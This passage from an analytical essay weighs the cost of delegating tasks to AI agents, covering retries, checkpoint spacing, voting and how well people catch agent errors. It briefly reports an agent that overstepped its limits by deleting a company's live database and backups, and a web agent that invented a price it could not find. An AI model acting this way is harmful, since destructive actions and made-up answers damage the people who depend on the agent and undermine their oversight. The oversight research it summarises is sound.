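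Runs are rarely independent, though, because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 60% of months, always fails on 20%, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 20%. Its overall success rate is 70%, above the 55% it needs. But after one failure, the month is probably one the agent always gets wrong, and a second run has only a 17% chance of success. The company should try this agent once and, if it fails, give the job to the bookkeeper.

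GDPval's last column has the same weakness, because it applies the average win rate to every retry. At the opposite extreme, GPT-5 would always win on the same 39% of tasks and never on the others. A second try would then add the cost of another review without ever succeeding where the first had failed, and two tries followed by manual work would cost $360, almost exactly the cost of doing the work without the model. The paper also mentions an effect in the other direction, as people improve their instructions after seeing a failure and get quicker at reviewing. A retry with a corrected instruction can succeed where repeating the original one would fail.

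### Work that is only partly wrong

A caught failure may still contain useful work. If the agent has matched 95 invoices correctly and got one credit note wrong, the bookkeeper might fix the mistake and recalculate what depends on it. Let g be the cost of repairing a failed result as a share of H. The term dH in the formula then becomes dgH:

S* = 1 − (H − a − v) / (dgH + (1 − d)L)

If repairs cost 40% as much as starting again, S* for the invoice job falls from 55% to 37.5%. The agent that succeeds 37% of the time would then almost break even. Delegating to it still wouldn't be a good deal, because repairs don't address the silent failures.

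An agent can save money even if it never produces a finished result. If the check catches every error, the invoice company saves money whenever finishing the agent's work costs less than $170, or 85% of the job's cost. This may be a better way to judge the models that Hong and colleagues tested. Their success rate is close to zero, but the best of them met about two thirds of the requirements, so the value of delegating to them depends on how much work the remaining third takes.

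The repair can take more than a third, because the missing part may be the hardest and a person has to understand the rest before fixing it. If the bookkeeper spends an hour trying to trace a wrong total back to step 12, gives up and starts again, g is greater than 1. At g = 1.3, S* is 61%. A time limit on repairs helps because the bookkeeper can stop before the repair takes longer than a fresh start.

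### Cost and task length

Longer tasks cost more to do by hand, but agents also fail at them more often. In *Agent Economics*, a forum post from February 2026, Stakenborg combined Ord's half-life model with the price of running an agent. In her main example, an agent with a 5-hour half-life takes 80 steps per hour of human work at $0.22 each, and the alternative is a person who costs $150 an hour. The company retries until the agent succeeds. The agent costs about a third as much as the person on a four-hour task and half as much on an eight-hour one. It costs 1.4 times as much on a 16-hour task and 40 times as much on a 40-hour task. A two-week task would need 65,536 attempts and cost $124 million, compared with $12,000 for the person.

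Retrying is hopeless for tasks far longer than an agent's half-life, and anyone facing 65,536 attempts would do the work by hand instead. Cheaper computing helps little, because halving the price of each step only halves the total cost, whereas doubling the half-life from 5 hours to 10 cuts the expected number of attempts at a 40-hour task from 256 to 16.

Her allowance for human review is small. It is at most $90, or 36 minutes of the person's time, and her table seems to count it once per finished task, although someone has to check every failed attempt to know that it failed. GDPval's reviewers needed 27% of the time that the task itself took. If we keep Stakenborg's prices for the agent but charge a review of that length for every attempt, the costs per success are:

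| Task length | By hand | Agent, constant hazard | Agent, falling hazard (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $600 | $417 | $439 |
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $1,489 | $1,231 |
| 16 hours | $2,400 | $9,190 | $4,026 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $658,000 | $28,700 |

If the hazard falls as a task goes on, delegating the longest tasks becomes far less expensive but still isn't worthwhile. The expense changes little near the break-even point and rises slightly for tasks shorter than the horizon.

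We can also find the longest task for which retrying could be worthwhile. Suppose the agent costs nothing, the check catches every failure, and each review costs 27% as much as doing the task by hand. S must then be above 27%. This limits tasks to 1.9 times the agent's 50% horizon with a constant hazard, or 2.9 times with κ = 0.6. The limits are about 9 and 14 hours for Stakenborg's 5-hour agent. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, they are about 30 and 46 hours on the kind of task used to measure that horizon. A silent failure with a large L would lower all of these limits.

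These calculations again treat attempts as independent, and relying on an average success rate can greatly understate how many attempts are needed. In the earlier mixture, half the tasks have a half-life of 16 hours and half have a half-life of one hour, so the agent's average success rate on four-hour tasks is 45%. The easy tasks need 1.2 attempts per success and the hard ones need 16, for an average of 8.6, whereas calculating from the 45% average gives only 2.2. A mixture like this also produces what looks like a falling hazard, so the more optimistic column of the table may be too optimistic for the very data used to justify it.

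### Why savings have to be timed

Every cost in the invoice calculation except the agent's fee and L is somebody's time, and people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one.

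Before starting, they expected AI to reduce the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but the tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning 38%. If the bookkeeper were equally mistaken about a four-hour reconciliation, it would seem to take 3 hours 12 minutes with AI but actually take about 4 hours 46 minutes.

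The slowdown is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The programmers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they knew their large projects so well that AI could help them less. Becker and colleagues warned against assuming that AI is no use in other settings or that later models would have the same effect. The more lasting result is that people who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had saved them time.

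METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Both estimates are compatible with a slowdown of up to 9%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The programmers may therefore have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they were poor judges of how much.

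METR considers its own figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off. Some participants ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

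One way to avoid this problem is to give everyone the same task, so that nobody can choose one that suits the AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program that trains AI models run faster. Those randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how either compares with working unaided.

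The invoice company can run a similar comparison on past months or single suppliers. It should choose the work first, then toss a coin to decide whether the bookkeeper does it by hand or with the agent. It should record the bookkeeper's active time, including writing instructions, checking and repairing, but not time spent on other work while the agent runs. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time would still save time if the check took up to 97 minutes, rather than the planned 30. Without a record, the company might not notice that checks were taking longer than that.

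Saving time also doesn't always save money. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, they typically reported that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Both figures may be too high, given how wrong the programmers in the first trial were. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard the project doesn't much need. For such tasks, the cost of delegating should be compared with the value of the result, not with H. A supplier report might cost the invoice company $200 to write by hand but be worth only $40 to the owner. If the agent and the check cost $30 in total, a perfect report gains the company $10, not $170.

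## Splitting a task and checking between the parts

So far the invoice company has checked the agent's work only at the end of the job, so a mistake at step 12 can ruin the 88 steps after it. The company could instead divide the job into parts, with a checkpoint after each one where it tests and saves the work. If a part fails the test, the agent repeats only that part.

The difference is largest on long tasks. Suppose a task has 500 steps, r is 0.99, and the agent starts again from step 1 whenever the final check finds an error. Only 0.66% of runs contain no error, so the agent needs an average of about 152 attempts, or about 76,000 steps (n/r^n). With a perfect check after every step, it repeats only the steps that fail and needs an average of about 505 steps (n/r), not counting the checks.

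### How far apart to put the checks

Real checks take time or money, so checking after every step can cost more than the errors do. Let each part have m steps, and let a check cost as much as c steps. One attempt at a part then costs m + c and succeeds with probability r^m, so finishing the part costs (m + c)/r^m on average. Dividing by m gives the cost of each step of progress:

(m + c) / (m × r^m)

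To find the m that makes this smallest, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero. Writing q for −ln r, which is almost equal to the error rate when errors are rare, we get

1/(m + c) − 1/m + q = 0, and therefore m(m + c) = c/q

The exact solution is m = [√(c² + 4c/q) − c] / 2. If checks are cheap, m + c is close to m, and the answer simplifies to

m ≈ √(c/q)

For c = 4 and r = 0.99, the exact answer is about 18 steps, and the simple formula gives 20. The 500-step task would then take the equivalent of about 730 steps, including checks and repeated work.

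| Steps between checks | Total cost of the 500-step task, in steps (c = 4) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,525 |
| 5 | 946 |
| 10 | 774 |
| 20 | 734 |
| 50 | 893 |
| 100 | 1,421 |
| 500 | about 76,700 |

Any spacing between 10 and 40 steps costs at most about 12% more than the best one. The company can therefore put its checks where the work divides naturally, such as after every four suppliers, without calculating r precisely.

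Here c is the cost of a check divided by the cost of a step. The agent costs $5 for 100 steps, or 5 cents a step, so c = 4 means a check costs 20 cents. That is enough for a program to do the check, but not a person. If the bookkeeper spends six minutes on each check, it costs $5 and c is 100. The best spacing is then about 62 steps, while the simple formula, which works only for cheap checks, gives 100.

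### Young's and Daly's formulas

Engineers faced the same choice when they ran long calculations on computers that crashed. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) gives the best time between saves as the square root of (2 × the time a save takes × the average time between failures). One IBM computer that Young knew failed about every 15 hours and took 15 seconds to save its work, so the best time between saves was about 21 minutes.

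In our notation, Young's formula is √(2c/q), which gives 28 steps where ours gives 20. The extra factor of 2 arises because Young assumed that operators notice a crash at once. The crash is equally likely to come early or late in an interval, so on average it destroys half an interval of work. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that this average holds whatever the distribution of failures. An agent that matches an invoice to the wrong order doesn't notice the error and keeps working until the next check, so the company loses the whole interval of work.

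For small error rates, the extra work per step is therefore about c/m + qm/2 for crashes and c/m + qm for hidden errors. Each sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, so the best m is √(2c/q) for crashes and √(c/q) for hidden errors.

*Optimal resilience patterns to cope with fail-stop and silent errors* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2017) derives both results from one formula that covers a mixture of the two kinds of error. If half of an agent's errors stop it immediately (a failed login, for example) and half stay hidden, the best spacing in our example is 23 steps.

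Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, refined Young's formula for computers that fail often. When a save takes five minutes and the computer fails every 24 hours, both formulas give an interval of about two hours. If it fails every 15 minutes, Young's formula gives 12 minutes and Daly's gives 9. Daly also found that restart time doesn't affect the best interval. With a slow restart, you lose more time at every failure, but saving more often doesn't prevent failures.

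### Checks that miss errors

All of this assumes that a check finds every error. Suppose instead that it misses a share b of the faulty parts. A part passes if it is correct, with probability r^m, or if it is wrong and the check misses the error, with probability b(1 − r^m). The chance that a part which has passed is correct is therefore

r^m / (r^m + b(1 − r^m))

If the invoice job is split into five parts of 20 steps, each part has an 82% chance of being correct (r^m). If the check misses one error in ten (b = 0.1), a part that passes is correct 97.8% of the time, and all five are correct 90% of the time, compared with 37% for the job without checkpoints. Checking has about the same effect as reducing the agent's error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step. The spacing of the checks hardly affects this result. Two parts of 50 steps would give 88%, and twenty parts of five steps would give 90%.

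The expected cost falls to about $72. The five parts and their checks cost $6 if every part passes the first time, and $7 with repeats. The bookkeeper's final check adds $25, and the 10% of jobs that still fail add $40, at the earlier average of $380 per failure. Delegating without checkpoints costs $271, and doing the job by hand costs $200.

That $72 is optimistic because it assumes that the final check still catches 90% of failures. The errors that reach it have already got past one check and are probably harder to find. If the final check catches only half of them, the cost rises to $147. If it catches fewer than about 22%, delegating costs more than doing the job by hand. The final check should therefore test something different from the earlier checks. If those compare invoices with orders, the bookkeeper could spend the last half hour comparing balances with the suppliers' statements.

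The calculation also treats retries as independent, but an agent may repeat the same error. A sensible limit is one or two retries, after which the bookkeeper does that part by hand.

In the worst case, where retries never fix anything, each part has a 16% chance of going to the bookkeeper, at a cost of $40, and the expected cost of the job is about $98. Most of the saving remains because the bookkeeper redoes only a fifth of the job for each part that fails, instead of all of it.

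False alarms do less damage. If the check also rejects one correct part in five, and retries are independent, the cost rises only from $72 to $83, because the agent's time is cheap. If a person had to investigate every alarm, the company would need a check that raised fewer false ones.

### Saving the work and going back

When a check fails, the company has to return to a saved version of the work that doesn't contain the error. Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, recommend checking the work immediately before each save, so that the latest saved version is always safe to return to.

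Several saved versions can all contain the same error if nobody checks them. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) calculated this risk for a large computer that keeps its last three saves and notices errors after a delay. If each save takes ten minutes, the best interval between saves is about 100 minutes, and the chance of losing everything during ten days of work is one in 2,617. If each save takes one minute, the best interval falls below 35 minutes, and the chance of losing everything rises to about one half. The three saves then cover less than two hours, so an error can spoil all of them before anyone notices it. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, likewise advise that when detection is very slow, the interval should be at least as long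 as the detection delay.

The invoice company can avoid this problem by keeping every version, since its files are small, but it still has to find the last good one. If there are 16 saved versions and the latest is wrong, the company can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the first error, and so on, which takes at most four tests. Aupy and colleagues suggest this search for systems where saving takes much less time than checking, as it does in most office work.

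When an agent goes back to a checkpoint, the agent's record of the task should also return to what it was at that point, because Sinha and colleagues found that models that don't reason before answering make more mistakes when their record contains earlier mistakes. Adding a short note about what failed ("the balance for this supplier is $40 too high") gives the agent the useful information without the faulty work.

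### What to check with

A program is the cheapest way to check anything the company can state as an exact rule. It can test whether the columns add up, whether each invoice matches one order, and whether the agent has used a credit note twice. It applies the same rule every time, but it finds only the errors someone thought to test for. Chen and colleagues report that a substantial share of apparent successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, were due to weak tests or answers that leaked into the models' training data.

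Comparing the result with a second source can reveal errors that nobody predicted. If the agent books a payment to the wrong supplier, for example, both suppliers' statements will differ from the company's books. The comparison works because the suppliers prepare their statements separately. A summary the agent wrote from the company's books would repeat any errors in them.

Programmers of large scientific calculations look for similar shortcuts. A 2014 report by Benoit and colleagues describes a method for solving equations in which two vectors should stay at right angles to each other. Checking whether they do takes much less computation than repeating the calculation.

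Quick checks can be worth using even if they miss many errors. Benoit and colleagues (2017) score a check that catches a share s of errors by dividing s/(2 − s) by the check's running time, measured as a fraction of the time needed for a thorough check and a save. If saving takes almost no time, a check that catches half of errors in 1% of the time scores about 33, while the thorough check scores about 1. Their best arrangement puts quick checks between the thorough ones, so that most errors are found early and a thorough check still protects each saved version.

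A second AI model can check things that are hard to express as rules, such as whether the agent's reason for a correction makes sense. Chen and colleagues see a general shift towards judging each step of a long task, because a single verdict at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Developers now train models called process reward models to score the steps.

The second model may have the same blind spots as the agent. Suppose the company's program misses 10% of faulty parts and the second model would miss 30%. If their misses are independent, only 3% of faulty parts get past both, and the success rate of the invoice job rises from 90% to 97%. If the model misses everything that the program misses, the success rate stays at 90% and the company has paid for a check that catches nothing new. Chen and colleagues warn of a related problem in research: if the signals used to train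 an agent and those used to evaluate it share assumptions about what counts as progress, both can be wrong in the same direction.

A model from another developer may share fewer of the agent's blind spots, but the company should measure this. It can take the faulty parts from its pilot, mix them with correct ones, and count how many of the faulty parts the second model identifies. Mistakes invented for the test may be easier to find than the agent's own. The checker should also see the original invoices, because an agent's written explanation can make a wrong match look reasonable.

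### Voting on a million steps

In voting, several copies of a model do the same step and the most common answer is used, so no separate checker is needed. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and failed almost completely with more.

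Meyerson and colleagues had the model make one move per call. It received only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, so its input didn't grow from one move to the next. It had to return the next move and the new position. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that had the wrong format or were longer than 750 tokens, because these often came from a model that had become confused. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, the system made all the moves without an error.

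If the correct answer has probability p and there is only one competing answer, the chance that the correct one wins by k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a required lead of k = 3 votes, voting picks the wrong answer about once in a billion steps. A million-step task then succeeds 99.9% of the time, but has practically no chance without voting. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

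The method depends on making each step very small. Copies of a model often agree on one move, but they rarely agree on every move in a long sequence, because each copy has many chances to make a mistake. At an error rate of 1%, giving each copy 1,000 moves at a time instead of one would make the whole task about 23,000 times as expensive for the same winning lead.

Voting also depends on errors differing from one attempt to the next. In an early test, no step went wrong in both of two runs over 10,000 sampled steps. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, especially when the system tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. One step took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. If the model had a 40% chance of getting such a step right against a single wrong alternative, voting until one answer led by three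 would reduce that chance to 23%.

This limit would probably affect the invoice job. If all its errors were random, voting with k = 3 would make the 100 steps almost certain to succeed and raise the agent's cost from $5 to about $15. But if half the errors are misunderstandings that every copy shares, voting leaves an error rate of 0.5% per step and a success rate of only 61% for the whole job.

Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the plan. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out clear instructions, and they acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve it. They got promising results in early experiments where models themselves divided up the task of multiplying large numbers, but they leave open which important problems can be broken down this far. In bookkeeping, a program can also do the steps that best suit voting, such as adding and comparing amounts. Voting can't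 supply facts that every copy of the model lacks, such as whether the owner agreed to a $40 discount.

Voting also uses more computing than a good check. Aupy and colleagues note that doing every calculation three times and voting on the result wastes at least two thirds of the computing. With c = 4 and a check every 18 steps, the 500-step task wastes about a third. Voting is therefore most useful when several attempts can produce comparable answers but no method that uses less computing can test them.

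### Where splitting fails

A check on each part can't correct a wrong plan. If the agent thinks the job covers invoices dated in March, when the owner meant goods delivered in March, every supplier's balance can pass its check and the final result will still be wrong. If such a misunderstanding affects one job in ten and the checks don't detect it, the success rate falls from 90% to 81%. The first checkpoint should therefore come after the agent has written its plan and before it starts work. A person can read a one-page plan in a few minutes, and an error in it would otherwise affect all five parts.

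Information can also get lost between parts. In the Towers of Hanoi, the next copy of the model needs only the disk positions, the strategy and the last move. But the invoice ledger doesn't include the instruction to treat one supplier's credit notes separately, or why the agent left an invoice open. Mittal's agents did worse when they lost earlier working they still needed. If each of the four handovers has a 2% chance of losing something essential, the success rate falls from 90% to 83%.

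Each part should begin with a list of the decisions and open questions so far and a full copy of the original instructions, because instructions that are re-summarized for each part lose more detail each time. The company should divide the job so that little information has to pass from one part to the next. Dividing by supplier works well because one supplier's balance rarely depends on another's. If the company instead divided the job into "match all the invoices" and then "explain all the differences", the agent would have to reconstruct in the second part why it made each match.

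Returning to a checkpoint restores the files but doesn't undo an email or a payment, so the agent should draft payments and send them only after the last check. Repeating a part can also repeat its effects. If the software crashes after the agent has paid a supplier but before it has recorded the payment, the agent will resume from the earlier checkpoint and may pay again. A fixed reference number for each payment prevents this if the payment system rejects repeated numbers.

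### Whether fresh starts are riskier

Splitting a task may make failure more likely. If an agent's hazard rate falls as it works, a fresh agent given the last 20 steps would start again at the higher rate of the first 20.

The arithmetic supports this if nobody checks the parts. The table compares one long run with five fresh runs, using the earlier Weibull curve and assuming that each part's difficulty depends only on its length. As before, the checks miss 10% of faulty parts.

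| Hazard | One run | Five fresh runs, no checks | Five fresh runs, checked | Expected cost with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (κ = 0.6) | 37% | 15% | 80% | $111 |
| Constant (κ = 1) | 37% | 37% | 90% | $72 |
| Rising (κ = 1.5) | 37% | 64% | 95% | $49 |

With a falling hazard, splitting the job without checking the parts cuts the success rate by more than half. When the company checks the parts, splitting is better than one long run for all three hazards.

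A fair comparison might also allow retries of the long run. That requires a way to recognise a successful run, and the same kind of check could test the parts. If the check is perfect and requires no work, then with κ = 0.6, repeating the whole four-hour job until it succeeds takes 10.9 hours' worth of work on average, while repeating each fifth of the job takes 5.9. Splitting is better for any shape of hazard, because a fresh agent is at least as likely to survive the first fifth of a job as to survive all of it. Only the work of checking, or losses at the handovers, can reverse this.

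The premise that hazards fall during a task is also doubtful. Zhao found no sign that they do and some signs that they rise. If they rise, a fresh start helps.

The company doesn't have to decide in advance whether to replace the agent at each checkpoint, because a checkpoint doesn't require a new agent. An agent whose work passes can carry on with its record intact and keep what it has learned about the job. It needs to go back only if its work fails. The company can use its pilot to compare a fresh agent with one that continues.

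If failures cluster near the start, evenly spaced checks are not the best choice. Benoit, Perotin and colleagues (2022) simulated computers under several patterns of failure and adapted the timing of saves to each. For patterns with many early failures, such as a Weibull curve with κ = 0.5, this nearly halved the average running time compared with Young's and Daly's even spacing. Their computers fail visibly, so the figure doesn't carry over to an agent's hidden errors. The invoice company can still apply the idea with little effort by checking the first supplier before the agent goes on to the other nineteen.

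## How well people catch an agent's errors

The cost calculations so far assume that the bookkeeper's half-hour check catches 90% of the agent's failures. If it caught only 40%, the break-even success rate for the invoice job would rise from 55% to 87%. Of 86 agent systems in use that Pan and colleagues studied, 74% also relied mainly on people to evaluate the results (cited in Wang and colleagues). Psychologists have spent decades studying people who supervise machines, and most of their experiments give little support for a figure as high as 90%.

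### Watching for rare failures

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how engineers automate whatever they can in an industrial plant and leave the operators to watch the machinery and take over when it fails.

People are bad at watching a display on which very little happens. Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to one for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

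Operators who only watch also lose the skill to take over. When they have to step in, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than before. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills.

Reading a finished reconciliation is more active than watching dials, so the half-hour limit may not apply to the bookkeeper, but the loss of skill probably does. After two years of only checking, the bookkeeper may forget which suppliers send their credit notes late, and a successor may never have learned it.

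Some failures happen too fast for a person watching to stop them. Bainbridge argued that a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent that deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

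### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking a machine less carefully than one should because it usually works. A bookkeeper who skims the agent's work because last month's was fine is complacent. Automation bias means letting the machine's advice replace one's own search for evidence, which can lead people to miss a problem the machine didn't flag or to follow wrong advice. A bookkeeper who accepts a $40 difference because the agent marked it "resolved" shows automation bias.

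Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explains both complacency and automation bias through attention. People become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't fix it.

In a 1993 flight simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants had to step in when the system missed one. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it kept switching between high and low. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of the missed faults.

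The bookkeeper will therefore probably catch more errors in a quiet half hour than in a half hour broken up by phone calls. People may also check a consistent agent less carefully than an obviously erratic one.

### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

A better agent can lower the detection rate even if the bookkeeper never gets bored. Suppose the bookkeeper is suspicious of each reconciliation to some degree. Wrong reconciliations look two standard deviations more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The bookkeeper has to decide how suspicious a reconciliation must look before it is worth redoing.

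Redoing the job costs $200, and accepting a wrong result costs $2,000, so it makes sense to redo any result that has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. That chance depends both on how the result looks and on how often the agent fails. If the agent rarely fails, a slightly odd result is probably still correct. The bookkeeper should then accept it, and will sometimes accept a wrong one. If suspicion follows a normal distribution, the best policy gives these results:

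| Agent's success rate | Failures caught (d) | Correct results redone | Silent failures per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 37% | 14 |
| 90% | 84% | 16% | 16 |
| 99% | 42% | 1% | 6 |

When the agent's success rate rises from 70% to 90%, it makes two thirds fewer errors, but slightly more errors go undetected. The company still saves money because the bookkeeper redoes far fewer correct results. At 99%, the agent makes a tenth as many errors as at 90%, but undetected errors fall by less than two thirds. A detection rate measured with a poor agent therefore overstates the share of a good agent's errors that people will catch.

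Detailed checking is also worthwhile only if errors are common enough. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed short financial briefs containing nine figures. The researchers told it to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, so it saves time only when the error rate is above 4.5% (27 minutes divided by 600). When the researchers also told the model the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, though not quite as their theory predicted. The test included no human reviewers.

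### More automation and worse recovery

Automation can range from highlighting information to interpreting it, recommending an action or carrying the action out. A pooled analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation was associated with better performance when the automation worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34).

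The trade-off was much stronger in the experiments comparing systems that only analyze information with systems that also choose an action, with correlations of 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. One likely reason is that people who choose the actions themselves stay aware of what is going on. An agent that reconciles invoices chooses nearly all the actions, so the bookkeeper may struggle to work out what happened when the total is wrong.

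These correlations are based on few experiments, especially for recovery. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such results predict how people perform in complex workplaces, which they consider fundamentally different from simple ones and essentially unpredictable. The analysis is a good reason to test whether the bookkeeper can still take over, but the company can't use it to predict how long that would take.

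### When an aid is worse than none

People can do worse with an automatic aid than without one if the aid is too unreliable. Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments in 2007 and put the threshold at about 70% reliability. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts it at around 75% and notes that people may keep relying on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

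The 70% figure does not set a minimum success rate for agents. It comes from research on aids that gave warnings or diagnoses, often while the person was busy with another task, and it refers to the share of those judgments that were right. An agent's success rate covers a whole job. The success rate at which an agent breaks even also depends on what errors cost and how easy they are to catch. For the invoice job, it ranged from 33% to 92% under different assumptions. A 60% success rate can be enough if failures are obvious, but even 90% may be too low if they are hidden.

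In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See argue that designers should aim for trust that matches what a machine can do, which sometimes means less trust. They also want trust to vary with the machine's ability from one situation to another. Suppose an agent gets 95% of domestic suppliers right and 35% of foreign ones, and a quarter of the suppliers are foreign. A bookkeeper who expects it to be right 80% of the time is correct on average, but will waste time checking domestic suppliers and miss too many errors on foreign ones.

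### When people and AI do worse together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

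The outcome depended on whether the people or the AI did better alone. When the people did, the combination beat both, scoring an average of 0.46 standard deviations above the people alone. Adding a person to a better-performing AI made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own.

In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

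For the invoice company, this suggests having the bookkeeper review decisions about disputed credit notes and leaving the arithmetic to a program, because a person who overrules correct sums adds errors. But the evidence for dividing work this way is thin. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and the average gain in those three was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

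Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference on average. In most of the experiments, the AI suggested an answer and the person chose from a fixed set of options, which is a much smaller job than checking the result of a hundred steps.

### Programmers checking a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, directly tested how well people check an agent's work. They asked 36 people who could program in Python to each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed them but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and edit its work.

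Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the automatic checks, but often their extra checks couldn't have revealed the defect. For example, they reran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero.

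In 35 cases, participants ran a test or otherwise produced evidence that exposed the defect, and they fixed it in 26 of those cases (74%). They fixed it in only two of the other 36. The main difficulty was therefore choosing what to test, although some people saw the evidence and misread it.

The detection rate also depended on the defect and the person. Participants fixed 75% of the hidden defects in the billing task but only 8% in another. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An experienced bookkeeper who has never used an agent may therefore catch more of its invoicing errors than someone who uses agents every day but knows less about invoices.

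A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence that a single good result may be enough to make people relax.

### People checking a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses websites. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

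In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks such as calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made one up, and only three of the participants noticed. The record of the agent's actions was so long that people found it tiring to read.

The second study compared three shorter displays. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written answer linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong number from a page, and a summary of the plan won't show that mistake.

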